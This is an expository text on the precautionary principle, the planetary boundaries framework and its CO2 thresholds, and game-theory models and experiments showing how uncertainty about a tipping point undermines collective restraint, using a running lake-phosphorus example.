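The *precautionary principle* covers a wider range of hazards than the safe minimum standard, which deals with the irreversible loss of renewable resources. It dates from the 1970s and now appears in many treaties. *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2004) reports that one survey found fourteen different definitions. A well-known statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even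 if science has not fully established cause and effect.

Many versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to whoever proposes the risky activity. Critics reply that nobody can prove an activity harmless, but as Seidl and Tisdell point out, a law must also specify how strong the proof has to be. The farms might have to show that 60 tonnes is safe beyond reasonable doubt, or only that it is more likely safe than not. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in its possible range, 60 tonnes is 80% likely to be safe, so it would pass the second test but not the first.

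Scientific standards of evidence can work against precaution. Researchers usually accept that an effect exists only if data like theirs would be unlikely without one. This protects them from announcing false discoveries. Quiggin notes that this rule is cautious only when it is safe to assume "no effect", which may not be the case for a regulator deciding whether to let the farms continue.

Quiggin defends the principle by arguing that formal models leave things out. He says these omissions usually make a risky plan look better than it is, and that the error is larger when the problem is less well understood. For example, a planner who uses only the most likely forecast leaves out rare disasters and combinations of failures. Quiggin cites the long record of investment projects whose returns fell short of such forecasts. He therefore treats precaution as a check on the decision process, not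 a formula. In the lake example, a regulator would calculate a limit and then set the cap below it, with a larger reduction for a poorly studied lake.

The weakest part of Quiggin's argument is the claim that omissions mostly make the risky option look better than it is. Planners of large projects have reasons to be optimistic, but a scientist modelling a lake may not. Models also leave out good surprises, such as a cheap way to remove phosphorus. The argument is most convincing where the harm is irreversible, because people can benefit from a good surprise later but cannot undo a bad one. It does not show how far below the calculated limit the cap should be.

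### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to strong versions of the principle. He argues that almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids such risks would rule out almost everything. In his view, people who think the principle provides clear guidance have overlooked some of the risks.

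Quiggin gives the example of restrictions on nuclear power, which might lead to more coal-fired electricity. In 1977, Bishop cited with approval the economist Allen Kneese's argument that the extra cost of coal was too small to justify the risks of widespread nuclear power. Coal is also a major source of carbon dioxide, a cumulative harm that hardly figured in such comparisons at the time. The same difficulty could arise at the lake if a cap of 50 tonnes might cause a famine.

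The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 with a narrower principle. He would choose by the worst case only under three conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. Bishop's condor example does not meet the second condition, because somebody asked to spend $299,999,999 would care a good deal about keeping it. The principle calls for a cap of 50 tonnes if the lake is a town's only drinking water and the farms can live well on 50. It gives no limit if a murky lake is only unpleasant and the farms badly need the extra tonnes.

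Bishop and Scott describe a test by the economist Charles Perrings for deciding which outcomes are realistic. Decision-makers consider how much each outcome would surprise them, then plan for the worst one they still find believable. If a threshold of 60 tonnes would not surprise the lake scientists but one of 55 would, the cap is set at 60. Bishop and Scott object that what people find believable changes as they learn more, which makes it a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

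Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answered Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which for him means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the standard of harm and evidence that justifies it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing, among the consistent precautions, the one with the fewest harmful side effects. If the bare possibility of disaster is enough to justify the cap on phosphorus, the bare possibility that the cap will cause famine is enough to reject it, so that standard of evidence is too loose. If the standard instead requires a known mechanism and several documented cases, the risk of a murky lake may meet it while the risk of famine may not.

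A cap that comes with help for the poorest farms would then be more efficient than the same cap without it. But where the evidence is good on both sides, as it may be for nuclear power and coal, more than one standard of evidence can be consistent, and each may lead to a different limit. The choice of standard is fairer if whoever makes it doesn't yet know which limit it will produce.

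## The planetary boundaries framework

The safe minimum standard protects one resource at a time, such as a species or an aquifer. In *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009), 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström, the founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, applied similar reasoning to the whole planet. They proposed limits for nine processes, including climate change, the loss of species and the use of fresh water, and listed the safe minimum standard and the precautionary principle among the ideas they built on.

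Each limit is a *planetary boundary*, and together the nine boundaries enclose what the scientists call a safe operating space for humanity. "Safe" means close to the conditions of the Holocene, the stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. Steffen, Richardson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Planetary boundaries* that they chose this standard because the Holocene is the only state of the planet known for certain to support societies like today's.

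### From a process to a number

Rockström and colleagues started with processes that help regulate the planet as a whole, such as the movement of carbon between air, sea and land, and picked a control variable for each. They wanted variables that apply to every part of a process, track it reliably and come with good data, but they were pragmatic in their choices. For biodiversity they chose a measure of the damage itself, the extinction rate. For ocean acidification they chose a chemical measure of how easily shells can form, and for phosphorus a measure of human pressure, the amount flowing into the sea.

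The next step is to estimate the zone of uncertainty, the range that probably contains the threshold or a steep rise in risk. The boundary then goes at the cautious end of that zone. For the lake, the boundary is 50 tonnes, the same limit that the minimax rule gives.

Where a threshold lies, and how well anyone can locate it, are scientific questions. Placing the boundary at the bottom of the zone of uncertainty instead of the middle is a value judgement. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the position depends on "the degree of risk the global community is willing to take". Choosing which processes to include also involves values, because it depends on which changes people consider unacceptable.

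The value judgement can determine whether a boundary counts as crossed. In 2009 the air held about 387 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, and the zone of uncertainty ran from 350 to 550 ppm. The boundary was set at the bottom of the zone, so the world had already crossed it. If it had been set in the middle, at 450 ppm, the same evidence would have put climate change within the safe operating space.

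### Carbon dioxide from 2009 to 2026

The figures of 350 and 550 ppm come mainly from geological records, which suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues inferred that a rise above 350 ppm might eventually melt some of the large polar ice sheets, with the risk growing as the concentration approaches 550 ppm.

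This evidence is about ice forming as carbon dioxide fell, whereas the present danger is ice melting as carbon dioxide rises. In a system with hysteresis, the two can happen at different concentrations. An ice sheet reflects sunlight, which helps keep it cold, so it may survive up to a higher concentration than the one at which it formed. If so, the zone is conservative. Rockström and colleagues mention this uncertainty but keep the range.

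"A safe operating space for humanity" gave another reason for caution, which was that climate models of the time left out slow responses to warming, such as shrinking ice sheets. The models implied about 3°C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, but included only fast responses, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. Adding the slow ones raised the estimate to about 6°C. Warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, and 350 ppm is about a third of a doubling from the pre-industrial 280 ppm. Eventual warming at 350 ppm would therefore be about 1°C on the lower estimate and 1.9°C on the higher one. At 450 ppm, it would be about 2.1°C or 4.1°C. If the higher estimate is right, only the lower concentration would keep warming below 2°C, the goal that governments were converging on in 2009.

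The 2015 edition kept the boundary at 350 ppm but lowered the top of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm, as a table from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography shows. Anything above the zone counts as high risk. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives the same upper limit for the 2025 edition.

| Edition | Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) | Boundary (ppm) | Top of the zone (ppm) | Distance through the zone |
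|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 387 | 350 | 550 | 19% |
| 2015 | 396.5 | 350 | 450 | 47% |
| 2025 | 423 | 350 | 450 | 73% |

Narrowing the zone lowered the high-risk level from 550 to 450 ppm. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion site to the latest assessment, gives a carbon dioxide concentration of 426 ppm. At 3 ppm a year, the world would reach 450 ppm in about eight years and 550 ppm in about forty. The change also makes it more likely that the world has already passed the threshold. The framework assigns no odds, but if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the zone, the chance of having passed it at 423 ppm is 37% with the old zone and 73% with the new one. Ice sheets respond so slowly that people might not notice the crossing for a long time.

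The boundary did not move, because it depends only on the bottom of the zone. Whichever zone is right, carbon dioxide would have to fall by 76 ppm from its 2026 level to return to the boundary. Ignoring the top of the zone makes the boundary hard to manipulate, like the minimax limit for the lake, but it also discards information, since the boundary would be the same whether the threshold was probably near 360 ppm or probably near 440 ppm.

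Climate change has a second control variable, *radiative forcing*, which is the extra energy that human activity causes the planet to retain, in watts per square metre. Its boundary is 1 and its zone of uncertainty ends at 1.5. The best estimate was already 1.6 in 2009, though with a wide margin of error, and Globaïa gives 3.1 for 2026. Forcing was therefore probably beyond its zone when the framework first appeared, while carbon dioxide is still within its own. The two measures differ because forcing also includes other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of air pollution. In 2009 these roughly cancelled out, and Rockström and colleagues warned that the carbon dioxide boundary might need adjusting if that changed.

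### What it means to have crossed a boundary

According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the world has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that all seven are further past their boundaries than in any earlier assessment. The table compares the original boundaries, from Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Table of the nine planetary boundaries*, with the 2026 ratings in Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. Later editions changed some of the control variables, so some of the ratings are not based on the 2009 figures. Nitrogen and phosphorus have separate rows but count as one process.

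| Process | Boundary in 2009 | Far end of the zone | Global threshold, as judged in 2009 | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide | 550 ppm | Several, in parts of the system | High risk |
| Biodiversity loss | 10 extinctions per million species a year | 100 | Likely only locally or regionally | High risk |
| Nitrogen | 35 million tonnes a year taken from the air | About 49 million | Unknown | High risk |
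| Phosphorus | 10 times the natural flow into the sea | 100 times | Probable, timing very uncertain | High risk |
| Chemical pollution | None set | None set | Unknown | High risk |
| Land use | 15% of ice-free land under crops | 20% | Unlikely | Increasing risk |
| Fresh water | 4,000 cubic kilometres a year | 6,000 | Regional ones only | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | 80% of the pre-industrial saturation level | 70% | Likely | Increasing risk |
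| Ozone layer | 5% loss | 10% loss | Well established | Safe |
| Airborne particles | None set | None set | Unknown | Safe |

Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large, abrupt or irreversible changes, and that the effects need not be immediate or drastic. The seven boundaries crossed so far are therefore not seven tipping points. Carbon dioxide above 350 ppm is in the range where its threshold may lie. Nobody knows of a global threshold for land, nitrogen or fresh water, so crossing those boundaries can't mean the same thing.

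One possibility is that many local thresholds add up to gradual damage overall. Suppose a country has a thousand lakes like the one in the earlier example, with thresholds spread evenly between 50 and 100 tonnes, and phosphorus rises equally in all of them. From 50 tonnes on, each extra tonne turns another 20 lakes murky, so the national damage rises steadily even though each lake changes abruptly. A national boundary of 50 tonnes marks the point where the first lakes turn. Someone could reasonably argue for 55, depending on how many murky lakes people will accept.

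One process can also weaken another. Clearing forests reduces the carbon that land can store, which pushes the climate closer to its own thresholds. But Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that the world stays within all the others. With seven boundaries crossed, that assumption no longer holds, and some of the boundaries may be too generous. According to We Don't Have Time, the 2026 assessment also raises the question of whether current models overestimate how well vegetation and soils will keep absorbing carbon dioxide.

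The number of crossed boundaries has risen from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025, but this exaggerates how quickly conditions have worsened. The 2009 edition had figures for only seven processes, and scientists first assessed all nine in 2023. The boundary for chemical pollution, now called "novel entities", shows how a new definition can add to the count. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Jahnke, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this boundary had no numerical value for more than a decade. In 2022 other researchers judged that the world had crossed it, because companies were introducing substances faster than anyone could assess them. The 2023 edition then set the boundary at zero for substances that have not been fully characterised.

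With a limit of zero, any release of a poorly understood substance crosses the boundary, and the boundary does not show how large the excess is. Jahnke and colleagues call the zero limit unattainable and undesirable for societies that rely on these substances. Two of these critics, Levke Caesar and Boris Sakschewski, worked on the 2026 assessment. The group proposes accepting a workable amount of uncertainty and tracking how much people produce, how much builds up in the environment, and how much harm it does to ecosystems. It has not yet put a number on the new boundary.

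### Can there be a boundary without a tipping point?

In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, criticised the framework for treating processes without global tipping points as if they had them. The ecologist José Montoya and colleagues made a similar argument about biodiversity in 2017. Some ecologists who were not criticising the framework read it the same way. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* states that the concept depends on the existence of ecological thresholds. If it did, the boundaries for nitrogen and land use would have little basis.

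Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen answered in November 2017 in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*, published by the Stockholm Resilience Centre. They quoted their 2015 paper, which states that a boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They assume that most of the processes, including biodiversity loss, have no such threshold. A process belongs in the framework because it helps to regulate the planet, whether or not it has a threshold.

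They are right about the definition. The 2009 paper explicitly allows for processes without a known global threshold, and sets those boundaries at a distance from a "dangerous level" instead. But it also encouraged the misreading by introducing all nine boundaries as a way "to minimize the risk of crossing critical thresholds". Its treatment of ozone is inconsistent too. The table lists the threshold as well established, but the boundary covers ozone outside the polar regions, where the text reports no clear threshold. The Antarctic ozone hole did involve a threshold, which people crossed unexpectedly.

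A natural threshold gives scientists a fixed point from which to set a boundary. Without one, they have to decide what counts as dangerous, so the value judgement is no longer confined to the last step. Even where a chemical threshold exists, it may do little to determine where the boundary should be. Shells made of aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate, start to dissolve when the water's saturation level falls to 1. The average in surface water was 3.44 before industrialisation, and Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 80% of that, or about 2.75. They wanted to keep polar waters from becoming corrosive and to preserve adequate conditions for most corals, but they called the figure subjective. The zone of uncertainty extends down to 70%, or about 2.4. In 2025, ocean acidification became the seventh boundary to be crossed, but it would still count as safe if the boundary were set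 at the lower end of that zone.

### Permission to go up to the limit

Another worry is that people will treat a boundary as permission to do damage right up to it. Montoya and colleagues summed up this attitude as "ecological ignorance is bliss, if human actions remain within limits".

In their 2017 reply, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen pointed out that species were going extinct at 10 to 100 times the boundary rate, so returning to the boundary would already require a transformation in how people manage land and sea. They also cited the ozone boundary, which the world crossed in the late 1980s. The world came back within it under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the responsible chemicals, and did not then resume the damage. They also argued that the complaint applies equally to targets that Montoya and colleagues preferred, such as protecting 17% of land and 10% of the ocean.

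The comparison with other targets shows only that they share the problem. The ozone example is encouraging, but governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, long before anyone had proposed planetary boundaries, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to them. The reply about extinctions is more convincing, since people can hardly treat a limit as permission for more harm when the world already exceeds it so heavily.

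The objection is stronger when the world as a whole is still within a boundary. Airborne particles are within the global limit, yet Down To Earth notes that they exceed safe levels in some regions, such as South Asia. A government there could cite the global rating as a reason to do nothing. Steffen and colleagues partly addressed this in 2015 by adding regional limits to several of the global ones.

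Some boundaries also allow damage to continue indefinitely because they limit only its rate. A boundary of 10 extinctions per million species a year allows about 1% of species to disappear every thousand years. Extinct species do not come back, so the losses accumulate, as they do under an annual allowance for each farm. Meeting this boundary would still be a vast improvement on the present rate.

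### How often do thresholds appear in nature?

The zone of uncertainty is also hardest to use for biodiversity. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues added an index of how much of an ecosystem's original wildlife remains. They set the boundary at 90%, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30%, according to a table from idw, a German science news service. With a zone this wide, the boundary's position depends almost entirely on the rule of choosing the cautious end.

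*Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes the range as too wide to be much use for policy. By one estimate, much of the Earth's land is already below the 90% mark, yet most ecosystems still function. Either the effects are still to come or the boundary is too strict, and these explanations call for opposite responses. By 2026 the assessment had replaced the index with the share of natural plant growth that people take for themselves.

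Montoya and colleagues denied that theory or data supported any level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop working properly. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied that ecosystems with more than one stable state contradict this. They added that their framework does not depend on whether such a threshold exists. That is true of the framework's definition, but a threshold would affect how worried people should be about going a little past a boundary, because a gradual decline leaves more time to turn back than a sudden collapse.

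The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues also cast doubt on thresholds in a meta-analysis, which pooled earlier results. According to *Special feature*, an overview of research on long ecological records, Hillebrand's team found no evidence of threshold behaviour along temperature gradients and concluded that researchers should stop expecting thresholds to provide a general way of managing nature. This is consistent with the doubts about sudden shifts in lakes.

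In response, the overview cites sediment records, which show ecosystems reorganising several times as their environment changed. These records cover centuries or more, so they can capture changes too slow for an experiment lasting a few years. However, an abrupt change in a sediment record does not prove a threshold existed, since the climate or another outside influence may have changed abruptly. Researchers may also be more likely to study places where something dramatic happened.

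Pooling results can also hide thresholds. If a thousand lakes each turned cloudy suddenly, but at different phosphorus levels, their average clarity would still decline smoothly as phosphorus rose. Davidson and colleagues allowed for this in their test on real lakes and still found little sign of two stable states.

On this evidence, sudden thresholds are probably less common than the early literature on tipping points suggested. This is a good reason not to base a limit on finding the threshold first, since a given ecosystem may not have one. But a finding about most ecosystems does not rule out exceptions, so it does not justify assuming that a particular lake or ice sheet will respond gradually.

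### Who sets the limit and who gets a share

Rockström and colleagues wrote in their 2009 paper that the position of a boundary depends on how much risk the global community will accept, but in practice the scientists chose it themselves. They all worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Australia. People on low-lying islands might have wanted a stricter carbon dioxide boundary, and farmers in countries that use little fertiliser might have wanted a looser one for nitrogen.

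The scientists can reply that they called their numbers rough first estimates and published the whole zone of uncertainty, so anyone who accepts more risk can choose a different point in it. They also left societies to decide how to stay within the boundaries. But the public mostly hears how many boundaries the world has crossed, and that count depends on where in the zone the scientists set each boundary. If an international body chose instead, the choice would have more legitimacy but would also be open to bargaining by countries that profit from a higher limit.

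A global boundary does not set how much each country may use, so every country can accept it and still expect the others to make the cuts. Divided equally among eight billion people, the 2009 nitrogen boundary of 35 million tonnes a year comes to about 4.4 kilograms each. Dividing it by cropland area would favour countries with more cropland per person, and dividing it by present use would reward those that already use the most. The Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that New Zealand and several European countries have assessed their own contributions against the boundaries. Each assessment has to adopt a rule for sharing, because the framework does not supply one.

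## Why groups fail to stay below an unknown threshold

A single owner of all hundred farms would stop at 50 tonnes if crossing the threshold caused a loss of 60. Now suppose each farm has its own owner and they share the loss equally, so each loses 0.6 if the lake turns murky. Each farm could use one tonne, but a cap of 50 tonnes allows it only half a tonne. A farm that uses the other half tonne anyway gains 0.5 and raises the chance of crossing the threshold by one percentage point. This adds 0.6 to the farms' combined expected loss but only 0.006 to its own, so every farm has the same reason to break the cap.

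If the farms knew where the threshold was, that reason would disappear. Suppose everyone knew that the lake turned just above 75 tonnes. Each farm could then have 0.75 tonnes, and a farm that took another quarter tonne would gain 0.25 and certainly lose 0.6. The same farms, facing the same loss, could therefore keep to a limit if they knew the threshold but not if they were too uncertain about it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg built a model that gives how much uncertainty is too much.

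### A game in which the total has to reach the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, model countries whose combined emissions cuts must reach a threshold, whereas a cap keeps total harm below one. For example, if the farms would otherwise release 120 tonnes and the lake turns at between 50 and 100 tonnes, they need to cut between 20 and 70 tonnes. Cutting 70 is certain to be enough, and it leaves the same 50 tonnes as the most cautious cap.

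There are N players. Each can cut up to qA units at a low cost, cA per unit, and some more at a high cost, cB. Every unit cut, whoever pays for it, also brings each player a small benefit b by slowing gradual climate change. (In the earlier formulas, b was the benefit of polluting.) If the total cut, Q, falls short of the threshold, every player loses X. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between Qmin and Qmax, so within that range the chance of catastrophe is

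(Qmax − Q) / (Qmax − Qmin)

Barrett and Dannenberg assume that cB > bN > cA > b. A cheap cut therefore costs less than the benefit to the group, but more than the benefit to the player who makes it. An expensive cut isn't worth making even for the group, unless it reduces the chance of catastrophe. They also assume that cheap cuts alone cannot take the total above Qmin.

In the laboratory game, ten players start with €11 each. A player can cut ten units at €0.10 per unit and another ten at €1 per unit. Every player receives €0.05 for each unit the group cuts and loses €15 if the group misses the threshold.

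### What the group wants and what a player does

The group makes all the cheap cuts in any case, because each costs €0.10 and brings the ten players €0.50 between them. That gives a total of N·qA, or 100 units. Going on to Qmax takes another Qmax − N·qA units, each with a net cost to the group of cB − bN, and saves the group a loss of XN. Full safety is therefore worthwhile for the group if

XN ≥ (cB − bN)(Qmax − N·qA)

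With a threshold between 100 and 200, the right-hand side is 0.5 times 100, or €50, and the left-hand side is €150. The group would gain from full safety even if Qmax were 400, twice what the players can cut. Each unit cut within the range reduces the chance of catastrophe by the same amount, so if one unit is worth its cost, they all are, and stopping partway makes no sense for the group.

Now suppose the others are each cutting their share of Qmax, and one player considers dropping an expensive unit. The player saves cB, gives up b, and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). Keeping the unit is worthwhile only if

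X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin)

When the threshold lies between 100 and 200, dropping the unit saves the player €0.95 and adds €0.15 to their expected loss. It saves the group €1 but costs it €2, of which €1.50 is expected losses and €0.50 is forgone benefits.

The same calculation applies to the next expensive unit, so the player drops all ten and is €8 better off. If all ten players do this, the total falls to 100, where catastrophe is certain. The cheap cuts then no longer protect anyone, and each costs its player €0.05 more than it returns, so the players drop those too. Each player ends €4 in debt, but would have finished with €10 if everyone had made the full cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and cutting nothing is its only Nash equilibrium.

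### The dividing line

Rearranging the second condition gives the widest range at which players will keep to the full cut:

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b)

Barrett and Dannenberg call the right-hand side the *dividing line*, which here is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 units. The table shows what happens when one player drops one expensive unit from the full cut, which saves that player €0.95 after subtracting the lost benefit.

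| Where the threshold may lie | Extra expected loss for that player (€) | Total cost to the group (€) | Do players keep to the full cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 15.00 | 150.50 | Yes, if the others do |
| 145 to 155 | 1.50 | 15.50 | Yes, if the others do |
| 140 to 160 | 0.75 | 8.00 | No |
| 135 to 165 | 0.50 | 5.50 | No |
| 100 to 200 | 0.15 | 2.00 | No |

In the first two rows, the players face a coordination game. Cutting nothing is still a Nash equilibrium because no player can reach the threshold alone, so the players need a way to assure one another that they will all act. But once they expect one another to make the full cut, nobody gains by dropping out. Laboratory groups behaved very differently with a range of 10 than with a range of 20, although they did not cut to zero as the theory predicts.

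In this model, science helps only if it brings the range below the line. Narrowing the range from 100 units to 50 would not change any player's best choice, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 would make restraint possible. Changing the costs can also make restraint possible. With a range of 20, players would keep to the full cut if the loss were €19 instead of €15, or if expensive cuts cost €0.80 instead of €1.

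The dividing line also falls as the group grows. If a hundred players shared the same total loss and the same total benefits, each would have only €1.50 at stake, and the line would fall to about 1.5 units. For the hundred farms, the line is 0.6 tonnes, so lake scientists would have to narrow the range of their estimate from 50 tonnes to 0.6 tonnes before the farms would keep to the cap out of self-interest.

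Barrett and Dannenberg apply the model loosely to the range of 350 to 550 ppm of carbon dioxide from the planetary boundaries work. Countries might all agree that 350 is the best limit and still let the concentration pass 550. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) suggests that this explains why governments agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it. The pledges are also consistent with a simpler explanation. Cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma in this model even without a catastrophe, so countries would have done too little in any case, and we can't tell from the pledges how much of the failure came from not knowing the threshold.

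### Why an uncertain loss does less harm

Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't weaken the incentive to cooperate the way uncertainty about the threshold does. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 units, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. If the group's contributions total 150, a player who withholds one unit saves €0.95 and loses €15 on average. Withholding all 15 of their units saves €5.25, which is still less than the smallest possible loss. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that if players care only about averages, the expected loss replaces the known loss in every condition.

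Uncertainty about the threshold has a different effect. As with the single owner, it makes the expected loss rise gradually instead of all at once at a known point. When a group knows the threshold, each player has a strong reason to hold back, because even a small lapse can bring on the whole loss. When the threshold is uncertain, a small lapse adds only a small expected loss, and most of that falls on other people. Barrett notes, not seriously, that a doomsday machine set to go off at an announced concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem by making the threshold known.

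The expected loss still has to be large enough. With a known threshold of 150, the group gains from reaching it if the loss is at least €2.50 each, but a player keeps to the full cut only if the loss is at least €5.25. If the loss is between those figures, knowing the exact threshold doesn't help. So uncertainty about the loss could matter if people disagreed about whether the average loss was high enough.

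In Barrett's own model, costs rise with each further cut, and countries can sign a treaty. One example has twenty countries and a known threshold of 600 units. The group gains from reaching the threshold if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, while a country keeps to its share if it would otherwise lose at least 421. When the threshold may lie anywhere between 550 and 650, the loss at which the group gains rises only to 78 per country. The loss at which a country keeps to its share rises to 9,923 in Barrett's table, although his formula for a country's best response implies 3,150, which is still forty times the group's figure.

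He also points out that a threshold equally likely to be anywhere in a range is a favourable case. The chance that the next unit makes the difference stays the same up to Qmax and then drops to zero, so Qmax is a natural target for everyone. If the odds follow a bell curve, the last few units before safety hardly reduce the risk, so there is no sharp drop to aim for. Players may then settle on a partial cut, but usually one far below what would be best for the group.

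### When more uncertainty brings more effort

*Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (McBride, 2006) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that wider uncertainty raises contributions if the prize is valuable enough. In the model, each player chooses whether to contribute, and everyone gets the prize if enough players do. A player contributes if the chance of being decisive is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of the prize.

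*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) gives an example that fits five neighbours petitioning the city for a project. The table shows the largest number of neighbours who petition in a Nash equilibrium when each listed number of petitions is equally likely to be the number required.

| Cost of petitioning, as a share of the project's value to each neighbour | Exactly 3 needed | 2, 3 or 4 needed | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 needed |
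|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When neighbours don't know how many petitions the city needs, more petitions could be useful, but each is less likely to be decisive. If the city needs exactly three, a fourth would be wasted. If it may need two, three or four, the fourth has a one in three chance of being decisive, which is enough for a neighbour with a cost of 30% but not for one with a cost of 45%. With five possibilities the chance falls to one in five, and only the neighbours with a cost of 15% still petition.

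This rule is nearly the same as Barrett and Dannenberg's. In their game, an expensive unit has a net cost of €0.95 and protects €15, so the cost is 6.3% of what is at stake. A range of 10 units gives each unit a 10% chance of being decisive, which is above 6.3%, and a range of 20 gives it 5%, which is below. While the chance stays above 6.3%, their model also predicts more effort as uncertainty grows, with the full cut rising from 150 units for a known threshold to 155 for a range of 10. McBride varies the value of the prize, while Barrett and Dannenberg hold it fixed and widen the range until restraint fails. When many people contribute to a diffuse harm, each person's stake is usually small compared with what they would give up by holding back, so restraint is more likely to collapse than to increase.

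Contributions need not fall to zero when some thresholds are more likely than others. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) gives an example with five players, in which contributing costs 14% of the prize and there is a 54% chance that one contribution is enough. One player contributes. A second contribution would raise the chance of success by 13 percentage points, just too little to justify its cost to the contributor. The group stays at a 54% chance, although if all five contributed, success would be certain and they would be about two thirds better off after costs.

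### Staying at a level already known to be safe

*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) studies users who start at a safe level, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's countries are on course to cross the threshold and must pay to avoid it. Diekert's users share a resource that refills completely each period, such as an aquifer that seawater may spoil. Past use has done no harm, so everyone knows the present level is safe. Crossing the threshold is immediately obvious and permanent, and it does the same damage however far the users overshoot. Diekert finds that staying at the safe level is a Nash equilibrium if that level is valuable enough. Otherwise, the users increase their use once, by more than is best for the group. If the resource survives, they can then coordinate on staying at the new level.

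Suppose ten users share an aquifer equally, and its threshold lies somewhere below 100 units of use a year. Each unit is worth 1, and crossing the threshold ruins the aquifer from the next year on. Each user values an income of 1 a year, starting next year, at 19 today. If the safe level is 80, each user draws 8 units a year, and that future income is worth 152 today. Taking one more unit brings a user 1 now. If the threshold isn't crossed, it also raises the level that everyone can share, which is worth another 1.9 to this user. But the extra unit carries a 5% chance of losing 152, an expected loss of 7.6, so the user is better off staying at 80.

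If the safe level is only 50, the expected loss from one more unit is 1.9, less than the gain of 2.9, so the users expand. Together they add about 13 units, with a 26% chance of ruining the aquifer, whereas a single owner would add 1.3. They expand in one step because several small steps to the same level would carry the same total risk and delay the gains. If the aquifer survives, they stay at 63. A group that started at 61 or more would not expand. With a hundred users instead of ten, the group would stay put only if the safe level were at least about 86, and a group starting at 50 would draw all 100 units and certainly ruin the aquifer.

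Diekert concludes that the contrast between known and unknown thresholds is no longer sharp once users choose repeatedly over time. But the users in his model still compare a private gain with their own share of the risk. At a safe level of 80, dividing the loss of 152 by the gain of 2.9 gives a line of 52 units, well above the remaining uncertainty of 20. At 50, the line is 33 and the uncertainty is 50. A high safe level helps because users have more to lose and there are fewer possible positions left for the threshold. Diekert also reports that Aflaki (2013), using a similar one-period model, found that users took more when uncertainty increased but might take less when ambiguity increased.

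Even where staying at the present level is an equilibrium, rushing to empty the aquifer is one too, because a user who expects the others to ruin it has no reason to hold back. The first equilibrium also depends on users seeing at once when they have crossed the threshold, since otherwise they cannot know that their present level is safe.

Groups find it even harder to limit a harm that accumulates. Users who limit their draw from an aquifer to 80 units can draw 80 units again the next year. But once the phosphorus in a lake reaches a cap of 80 tonnes, farms can release only as much as the lake sheds. If it sheds none, they have to stop altogether, and their only reward is clear water, which a farm that breaks the cap also enjoys for as long as the lake survives.

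## Experiments on threshold uncertainty and on what restores cooperation

In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, players contribute nothing when the range of possible thresholds is too wide. People are often more generous than such models predict, so Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction in 2012 with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played the model's ten-player game with poker chips as the units, and each could buy ten cheap chips and ten expensive ones.

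### Known and unknown thresholds

Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the loss for missing it was either exactly €15 or anywhere between €10 and €20. Before buying any chips, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were non-binding. At the end, a computerised spinning wheel picked any value that was still unknown.

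With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. All ten groups that did not know how large the loss would be were among them, so impact uncertainty did not increase the number of catastrophes. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, all of which suffered it when the wheel was spun.

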